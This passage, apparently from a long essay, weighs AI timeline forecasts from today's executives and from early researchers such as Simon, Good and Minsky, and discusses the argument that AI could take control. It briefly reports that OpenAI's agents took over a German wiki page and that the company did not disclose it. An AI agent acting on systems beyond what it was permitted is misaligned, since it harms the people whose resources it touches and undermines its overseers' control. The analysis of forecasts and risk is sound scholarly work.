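Even a forecast that came true on time would have shown little about how fast AI improves AI. In October 2025 Amodei told Benioff that engineers with these tools end up "10 times more productive". Four months later, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he estimated that coding models sped up the company's overall progress by 15 to 20%, and by perhaps 5% six months before that. He called the 90% figure "a very weak criterion". The two estimates can both be honest, since the first concerns programmers and the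 second the whole process, but a listener who heard only the first would have badly misjudged the overall speed-up. METR has since estimated a much larger speed-up. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, adds that as AI takes over coding, the companies' staff spend a shrinking share of their time on it.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that OpenAI might "totally fail at this goal". The deadline was clear, but the meaning of "intern" was much less so.

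On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines such an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". The announcement did not give a number of chips. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

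On September 29, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, told a conference that the company's models now completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. On the rest, the models either failed or needed help. This is consistent with the definition, because "under human direction" allows for help and "can carry out" sets no success rate. A system that finished 10 out of 100 three-day tasks and one that finished 90 would both count as able to carry out tasks of that length.

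The word "intern" fits the results of outside tests fairly well. In Epoch AI's trial, GPT-6 Astra botched a pilot experiment, which is the kind of mistake a supervisor expects to catch in an intern's work. The forecast so far as it went came true, although OpenAI had chosen a target it was unlikely to miss by much. Altman deserves some credit for naming a specific month in advance, since the announcement would have been embarrassing if the system could handle only hour-long tasks.

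The March 2028 target matters more to the doomsday argument. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, which people at OpenAI still do. OpenAI could make the forecast easy to judge by publishing, well before the deadline, what kinds of projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed, and which outsiders will judge the results.

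### Musk's missed dates

Musk told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this didn't mean everything would "go to hell" by then, only that things would get "unstable or weird". In April 2024, he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AGI, which he defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, would arrive "probably next year, within two years".

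By July 2025, AI models were not vastly smarter than humans overall, though they were arguably smarter in some ways, since they could recall more facts than any person and write much faster. That month, models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while some teenage contestants solved all six. In October 2025, the best AI agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

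The second forecast's deadline passed in April 2026. In May the leading models still scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which people can solve. An AI smarter than the smartest human should be able to work out the rules of a simple game.

Musk's own later statements also count against him. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. He wouldn't have needed a new date if he had thought the old one was right. (His promises about self-driving cars have a longer history of the same kind.)

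Musk's predicted date has moved later by less than the time that has passed. In 2020 he expected to wait five years, and in January 2026 he expected to wait one or two. If he had said "five years from now" each time, his forecasts would contain no information about progress. They have tracked real progress, though the dates have been too early. His first claim was also stronger than the later ones, so his forecast has slipped by more than the dates alone suggest.

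### Forecasts that can't fail

Musk's 2024 forecast could be proven wrong because it had a deadline and a demanding definition. Several others in the table lack one or the other. Altman's "few thousand days" has no clear end, since 2,000 days from the essay would be March 2030 and 5,000 would be June 2038. Amodei forecast in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", with "ways it could take much longer", as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. His forecast would still be true if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2040.

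A vague forecast can also be too easy to fulfill. In June 2025, Altman predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 certainly qualifies. But a month before his prediction, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a new method for multiplying certain small grids of numbers. If that method counts as a novel insight, such systems already existed when Altman made his forecast.

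Huang's answer to whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. In 2024 he said that within five years AI would do well on every test people could list, which he offered as one meaning of AGI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it instead as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked how many years away that was. Huang said AGI had already been achieved, but added that the company wouldn't have to last and that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero. AGI had therefore arrived by Fridman's definition if a company that collapses after a few months counts, but not by Huang's earlier one, since AI still did badly on many tests. He could defend either answer, so neither reveals much about what he expects machines to do.

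Amodei's recent forecasts are easier to check. In March 2025 he was 70 to 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, and able to do any remote work, would exist within two to four years. In February 2026 he told Patel that he had a "50/50" hunch they would arrive in one to three years and was 90% confident they would arrive within ten. Nobody can refute a single forecast of this kind, because even a 90% chance leaves room for failure, but a forecaster who makes many of them builds a record that others can check.

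Parts of his definition can also be checked separately. An AI that solves problems mathematicians couldn't solve for generations arguably meets the Nobel standard in that field. A system that matches professionals on 41% of freelance projects is still far from doing "any remote work". When Patel asked about the full set of abilities in February, Amodei said that "we would know it" if it existed, and that it clearly didn't.

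### What the companies gain from such talk

Critics argue that these forecasts are better seen as marketing or lobbying. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that the doomsday thesis draws attention away from the growing power of a few companies, and that a speculative investment boom inflates it further. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* similarly criticizes the promise of AGI as a way to justify enormous spending and put off questions about who benefits. From the other side of politics, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

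Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Safety rules can favor large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. According to Infobae, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A $20 million compliance program would cost about 0.1% of that, but it could use up a startup's entire budget.

The case for suspicion is strong in places. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, called for an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Business Standard) reports that the company's filing for investors describes AI that helps build better AI as both a considerable safety risk and a process "further strengthening our leadership position". In his September essay, Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give the leading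 developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller rival could reasonably see that as an agreement to keep the current leaders ahead.

Other evidence fits less well with the claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that protect them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The warnings also haven't produced protective federal rules. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reports that Trump has signed orders to limit state regulation and preferred a voluntary arrangement with developers to a strict mandate.

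AI companies' interests also don't all lead to the same forecast. The head of Baidu, which sells AI in China, said AGI was "more than 10 years away", according to a list of predictions kept by Glenn Lockwood. Huang wants customers to believe that AI will become extremely capable, but he doesn't want them to believe that governments should stop them from buying chips.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

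The argument is also older than the companies, so commercial interest can't explain where it came from, though it can explain why some executives repeat it now. I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, and Omohundro and Bostrom developed it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he cofounded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

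Some of today's warnings come from outside the industry. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". MIRI sells no AI, but it depends on donors who worry about the same danger, so its staff aren't entirely disinterested either.

A warning is more convincing if giving it requires a sacrifice. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon gave up shares that would have been his two months later. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His best-known example is the decision to hold back the first version of Claude for about six months, which let ChatGPT reach the public first. These are the company's own accounts, and whatever it gave up has not crippled it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times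 that of the last quarter of 2024.

Companies are also slower to publicize some dangers than others. Fortune reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose that its agents took over a German wiki page, and that evidence of the incident emerged only days before the company published detailed figures on how much its agents sped up research. Both the incident and the figures concern the risks of capable AI, but only the figures also make the product look impressive.

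An executive's motive to exaggerate makes a forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an executive would predict superintelligence soon if it is near, and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the prediction helps to raise money. A listener who thought it 50% likely that superintelligence is near should raise that estimate only to 53%. If the executive would make the same prediction only 20% of the time when superintelligence isn't near, the estimate should rise to 82%. Once such forecasts are discounted, the question depends on evidence that doesn't require trusting executives, such as proofs that anyone can check and tests that outsiders run.

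El Louadi does offer such evidence. He argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in AI, and he cites shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models were improving. His broader point was reasonable in November 2025, and he accepted that the data didn't rule out a later acceleration. Since then, METR has found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed. That isn't the runaway process Good described, but there is now more evidence of self-improvement than when El Louadi wrote.

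### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Even sincere warnings about extinction could do harm if they distract people from lost jobs, biased software and false information. El Louadi thinks the public comes to accept present harms in exchange for preventing a future catastrophe.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society, or its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

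Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In all the experiments, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence that more concern about one danger doesn't leave ordinary people with less for another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants saw a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. The experiments also measured concern, which doesn't have to be divided between problems the way time and money do. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI, each day it spends on extinction leaves one fewer for biased hiring software. A foundation's budget and a newspaper's front page are limited in the same way. El Louadi's complaint about misdirected policy and funding is about choices of this kind, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

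## The record of overpromising in AI

Several of the scientists who founded AI predicted in the 1950s and 1960s when it would reach human level, decades before company heads made such forecasts. Their dates passed long ago, and people who doubt today's forecasts often bring this up. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), studying the question for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, read several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that some early researchers had been far too optimistic, but that later writers had exaggerated some of the most famous examples.

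### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. The two had helped build one of the first AI programs, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

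| Simon's prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
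| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | Did not happen |

Simon had some evidence. One program had learned to tell an O from an A, another played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned his audience that there were still very few such examples.

Chess is the easiest of the four to check. In 1968 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy bet that it wouldn't, and he won the deciding match in 1978 by 4.5 points to 1.5. The program won one game, which *Chess and Informatics* describes as the first a computer had won against a master. Another program beat a grandmaster in 1988, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

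Simon expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and he acknowledged that he was off by a factor of four (*A Prediction Ahead of its Time*). In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he still called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. That is a generous description of a forecast that missed its deadline, but he was right that a computer would eventually become champion.

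Mastering chess mattered less than Simon's generation had expected. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers believed that great chess depends on the same principles as all other intelligent behavior, so a machine that mastered chess would have mastered thinking. Deep Blue played chess better than anyone alive but could do nothing else. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, stressed that its strength came partly from knowledge of the game and not just from speed. But knowledge of chess doesn't help a machine with other tasks, such as translating a letter.

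### Twenty years, 1978 and a generation

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding text is milder. Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should specialize in what it does relatively best. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary, for example, should still operate and leave the typing to him. Simon therefore expected people in 1980 to keep many jobs, such as driving earthmoving equipment and serving customers face to face.

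The context changes what he predicted, but the prediction was still wrong. He forecast machines that could technically do any job, not HLMI, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper than people. In 1980 no machine could clean a hotel room.

On at least four occasions, I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, gave a date for it or for the machine that would start it.

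| Year of forecast | Good's date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | More likely than not by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | About 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good pushed his predicted date sixteen years later. Elon Musk has also pushed back his dates for AI smarter than people, but by less than the time that passed between predictions.

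Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but that the human form took only a million of them. He concluded that the hard part would be to build a machine with the potential of a small lizard. After that, a baby would cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a little more than that. He was right that seeing and moving are harder than they look, but engineers didn't have to solve those problems first. AI was proving famous theorems in 2026 while robots still had trouble with household chores.

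Good thought machine intelligence probably had no upper limit, but he also allowed that he might be wrong. If there was a limit, he wrote, people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, mostly without inspiration, which describes the chatbots of 2023 quite well.

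Marvin Minsky of MIT, another founder of the field, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was in his thirties, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before machines had done so. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant the 1990s, when the field's best-known achievement was a chess computer.

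### The quotation that Minsky denied

The most quoted early forecast may never have been made. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as saying that a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. A few months after it began to educate itself, its powers would be "incalculable".

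Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers behind Shakey, complained that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office when the team had never shown him a demonstration. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". According to the article, Shakey was ready to explore the moon alone for months, but a historian Muehlhauser cites says the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

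Nobody can now prove what Minsky said, but three to eight years is much shorter than the generation he had predicted in print three years earlier, in 1967. The 1967 prediction is a better example of his overconfidence, because nobody disputes that he wrote it and it also proved wrong.

Darrach also attributes to Minsky much of today's doomsday argument. In his account, Minsky warned that a computer that could design a better computer might start a spiral that "could get out of control", and that people could hardly unplug a system that ran the economy, because that would be like cutting off their own food. Darrach also quotes him as saying of the machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Darrach is an unreliable reporter, but the argument's merits don't depend on who made it, and the failure of the timetable doesn't refute the reasoning about control.

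Writers have also exaggerated the ambitions of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* claims that the organizers expected to simulate every feature of intelligence in one summer. In their proposal, as reproduced in Dr. Dobb's, they hoped only for "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems. Even that was too hopeful, and fifty years later McCarthy, one of the organizers, said the workshop had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought".

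### A poll of 67 computer scientists

Public statements by a few famous people are a poor guide to what a profession believes. The earliest known poll on human-level AI, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, and Muehlhauser gives the answers on when computers would reach the level of an adult human.

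| Answer in 1972 | Share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | Too early |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | Too early, unless the first chatbots count |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | Not refuted |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) About three-fifths of these scientists were therefore too optimistic, but few of them by as much as Simon or Good. Grace (2015) calculates in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in most of the surveys that followed. The poll offered only about five possible answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have picked fifty. Even so, the experts of 1972 did not generally predict "twenty years", despite the common joke that experts always have.

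The poll also covered the risk of a "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The results warrant some caution because, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes, Michie said little about how the poll worked. But these scientists had no AI products to advertise, and many took the danger seriously even though most expected such machines to be a long way off.

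### Why translation and general problem solving stalled

The first large disappointment was machine translation, which the US government had funded generously in the hope of reading Soviet science. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then canceled its funding for the field.

Michie blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding what it was about. He borrowed an example from Terry Winograd of MIT, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. In a second version, the reason is that "they" advocated revolution. A reader knows at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. A translator into French has to know too, because French uses "ils" for the men and "elles"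 for the women. Grammar and a dictionary don't help, since the two sentences have the same structure. The answer depends on knowing what councils worry about and why people protest, and nobody could write down all such knowledge as rules.

The obstacle was real and lasted for decades. Language models now handle such sentences routinely because they have learned the necessary background from enormous amounts of text.

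The second disappointment concerned problem solving in general. In 1973 James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, assessed the field for Britain's main research funder. The funder published his survey with replies from several researchers, including Michie, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking eight ahead means considering more than two trillion.

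Michie disagreed with Lighthill about the field's prospects but not about this difficulty, which he called the AI researcher's "natural enemy". He illustrated it with the puzzle of removing two squares at opposite corners of a checkerboard and trying to cover the remaining 62 with 31 dominoes. A program that tries one arrangement after another makes no progress, and on a larger board it would never finish. No arrangement can work, because every domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. A program given these facts solves the puzzle immediately, but no one knew how to make a program find them for itself.

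After Lighthill's survey, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency also cut back, partly because Congress had told it to fund work with a clear military purpose. Historians call such a collapse in funding and confidence an AI winter, but their accounts of this period conflict. One history that Muehlhauser consulted dates the winter from about 1973, while another describes 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

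They agree that researchers became more careful. In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. He wanted 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and said it might take "five to 500 years".

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding for AI recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs in which engineers write down a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The first commercial success, R1, worked out which parts a customer's computer order required. By 1986 it was saving its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

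In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored much of the money it had cut after Lighthill's survey. A 1983 paper from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, reported many signs that the field's long-predicted upswing had begun.

Experienced researchers were uneasy. At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster and urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter", a term that originated there. Minsky said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

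The winter came anyway, in the late 1980s. An expert system contained only what engineers had typed in, so it failed, often absurdly, on any case the rules didn't cover. It didn't learn from its mistakes. Engineers had to rewrite rules for each new product or regulation, and in a system with thousands of rules, changing one could interfere with others. Many companies also ran these programs on expensive special-purpose computers, whose market collapsed in 1987 as ordinary machines caught up.

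Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the thinking computers it had promised. Its engineers had built machines that could carry out many steps of logic at once, but few customers wanted these machines because ordinary chips were improving so fast. *The New York Times* reported that June that Japan had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone.

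This second failure is weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI than people often suppose. Muehlhauser concludes that investors in the 1980s were mainly excited about narrow commercial products. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power and had little connection to expert systems.

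### Radiologists and robotaxis

A later forecast concerns a single job, so it is easier to check. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. The clinic also used AI widely, to sharpen images, flag possible problems and take measurements. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

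Besides analyzing images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and answer for mistakes. Most of the early programs looked for one kind of problem, such as a bleed in the brain, and could lose accuracy on images from another hospital. Following Hinton's 2016 advice would have contributed to a shortage of doctors, even if programs eventually read scans as well as he predicted.

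Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted self-driving cars too early. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could intervene, and began removing the employee from some cars in January 2026.

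A self-driving car can seem almost finished long before it is safe to use without supervision. If it needs help once every thousand miles, a passenger could ride in it for weeks and notice nothing wrong. But an American who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to take over 13 times, and watch the road constantly to be ready.

In October 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Robotaxis had arrived in the year Musk named, but only in one small area and from a competitor. He misjudged his own company and how fast the technology would spread, but he was right that cars could drive themselves.

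### The argument from past failure

Critics usually leave the inference from this history unstated. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Experts have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the dates they gave have passed without it.
2. Today's forecasters resemble them. They too are experts, excited by recent progress, who assume it will continue.
3. So today's dates are probably too early as well.

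Conversable Economist argues that the overoptimism of 1957 suggests the most imaginative experts may be so excited by their own advances that they underestimate what remains to be done, though this doesn't prove that later optimism is mistaken.

The first premise is true of Simon, Good and Minsky, but they are a small sample. Muehlhauser finds that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect afterwards. The early optimists also knew one another's work and shared the same mistaken assumptions, including the one about chess, so five of them being wrong is closer to one failed forecast than to five independent ones.

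The best-known attempt to use a larger sample is by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*. From a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date for AI comparable to a human. The commonest forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the person made it. If forecasters in every decade say "about twenty years", their answers can't be responding much to the evidence. (Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.)

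Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. This finding, which people still repeat, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Five people, including I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong counted the forecasts again by group.

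| Group | Forecast AI in 10 to 25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who were trying to build AGI or who wrote about the future for a living tended strongly to predict that AGI would arrive in 10 to 25 years. Other AI researchers showed a much weaker tendency to do so, and nearly as many of them expected it to take more than 75 years. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little.

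The sample is also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this collection to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who think AI is two centuries away seldom publish their forecasts, so public forecasts tend to give earlier dates than the profession as a whole expects.

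As for the second premise, today's forecasters have much more evidence. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the committee on machine translation, asked how long he would have to wait for such things and whether he would live that long. Researchers in 1961 were extrapolating from programs that handled small, well-defined problems, whereas forecasters in 2026 can look at systems that already do days of skilled work, if unevenly.

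But forecasters can still make the same kind of mistake. In 1982 *Fortune* described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the belief that success with a simple system is the first step toward a practical intelligent machine. Hinton reasoned similarly in 2016 when he concluded that machines able to read images would replace a profession. Someone who concludes from a perfect test score that a machine can run a company may be making the same mistake now. Today's forecasters may also be missing something that AI lacks, as Minsky did with his own programs.

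The argument has a more basic weakness. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed must have been wrong, whether the technology is a year away or will never arrive. People who predicted powered flight had the same record of failure until 1903.

The time already spent trying to build human-level AI is some evidence of how soon it might arrive, and an old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns that time into a rough estimate. If something hasn't happened in *n* years of trying, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop, so the chance of human-level AI in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. The rule is imprecise. In 1966, after only ten years, it would have given 48%, which was much too high. It also ignores everything that machines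 have learned to do. Still, someone who considers only past failure would have to accept a chance of about 12% and couldn't rule out human-level AI in the next decade.

It is also impossible to measure how reliable current forecasting methods are, because too few of their forecasts have reached the dates when they can be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

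### Sceptics who were wrong

If wrong forecasts discredit a group, they discredit sceptics of AI too. The most famous early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people rely on a feel for the situation that nobody can turn into explicit rules. In chess, for instance, a strong player sees at once which part of the board matters, while a program has to work through the possible moves.

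Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's paper unconvincing but was impressed by it. He thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. The failures of translation programs and expert systems fit Dreyfus's account well.

Dreyfus did much worse at predicting what would come next. In a talk on past forecasts, Armstrong says Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. In his paper, Dreyfus made fun of how badly computers played chess. Two years later he played Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, and lost. He insisted afterwards that he had only described the programs of the time, which is partly fair. But Deep Blue later beat the world champion using the approach he thought was nearing its limit, examining some 200 million positions a second with rules that people had written.

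Chess experts made the same mistake. One recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed at Simon's forecast because he knew too much about chess. His doubt seemed justified for thirty years after the forecast's deadline.

The most damaging scepticism came from Minsky, who is usually cited as an optimist. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, with a single layer of adjustable weights, cannot learn certain easy tasks, such as reporting whether exactly one of two switches is on. The proofs were correct, and funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing. But networks with more layers can learn such tasks, and today's language models are multilayer networks.

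Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made better predictions than either side. In the early 1960s he suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of machine in which no single component has a describable job. He expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two. He also warned that people extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are often "far too conservative". Many forecasts made since 2020 have underestimated progress in this way.

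### How much to discount a date

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a year, and to move most such dates later, but it doesn't give a fixed correction. Simon's forecast for chess was off by a factor of four. Good's guess of 1978 was 16 years ahead when he made it, and 64 years have now passed, so it is off by at least the same factor. But Waymo's self-driving cars arrived about when Musk predicted that some company's would.

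Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was then little more than four years away. Multiplying that time by the factor of four gives about 17 years, which moves the date to 2043 or 2044, when today's students will be in the middle of their careers. A government that would act on a warning about 2030 might reasonably respond differently to one about 2043, but it would hardly ignore it.

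Doubting the predicted dates also doesn't make it impossible for AI to surpass human intelligence. Computers did become chess champions, prove theorems, translate scientific papers and drive taxis, all after some people had confidently promised these things too soon and others had dismissed them. Delay is evidence that a problem is hard, but showing that nobody can solve it takes a separate argument about what machines can't do, and several such arguments have already failed.

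Missed forecasts also don't show that superintelligence would be safe. The forecasts of Simon and his colleagues failed because the machines didn't exist, so nobody has observed such a machine behaving well. Whether it would take control depends on its goals, its abilities and people's means of stopping it, regardless of whether it arrives in 2030 or 2070. A later arrival would help only by giving people more time to study these factors.

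Good saw the two matters as separate. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he emphasized the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. He expected the machine in about 1994, 24 years later. If his readers had taken up the suggestion, they would have had more than half a century to work on the problem.

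## How forecasters have scored, and what their probabilities of extinction are worth

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI from before 2020 mostly gave dates that were too early. Many forecasts made since then have underestimated AI progress. Recent forecasts are also easier to score, because several organizations now ask large groups of people precise questions about AI, each with a deadline and a numerical answer that can be compared with the outcome.

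### Tournament results since 2022

In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. They spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another.

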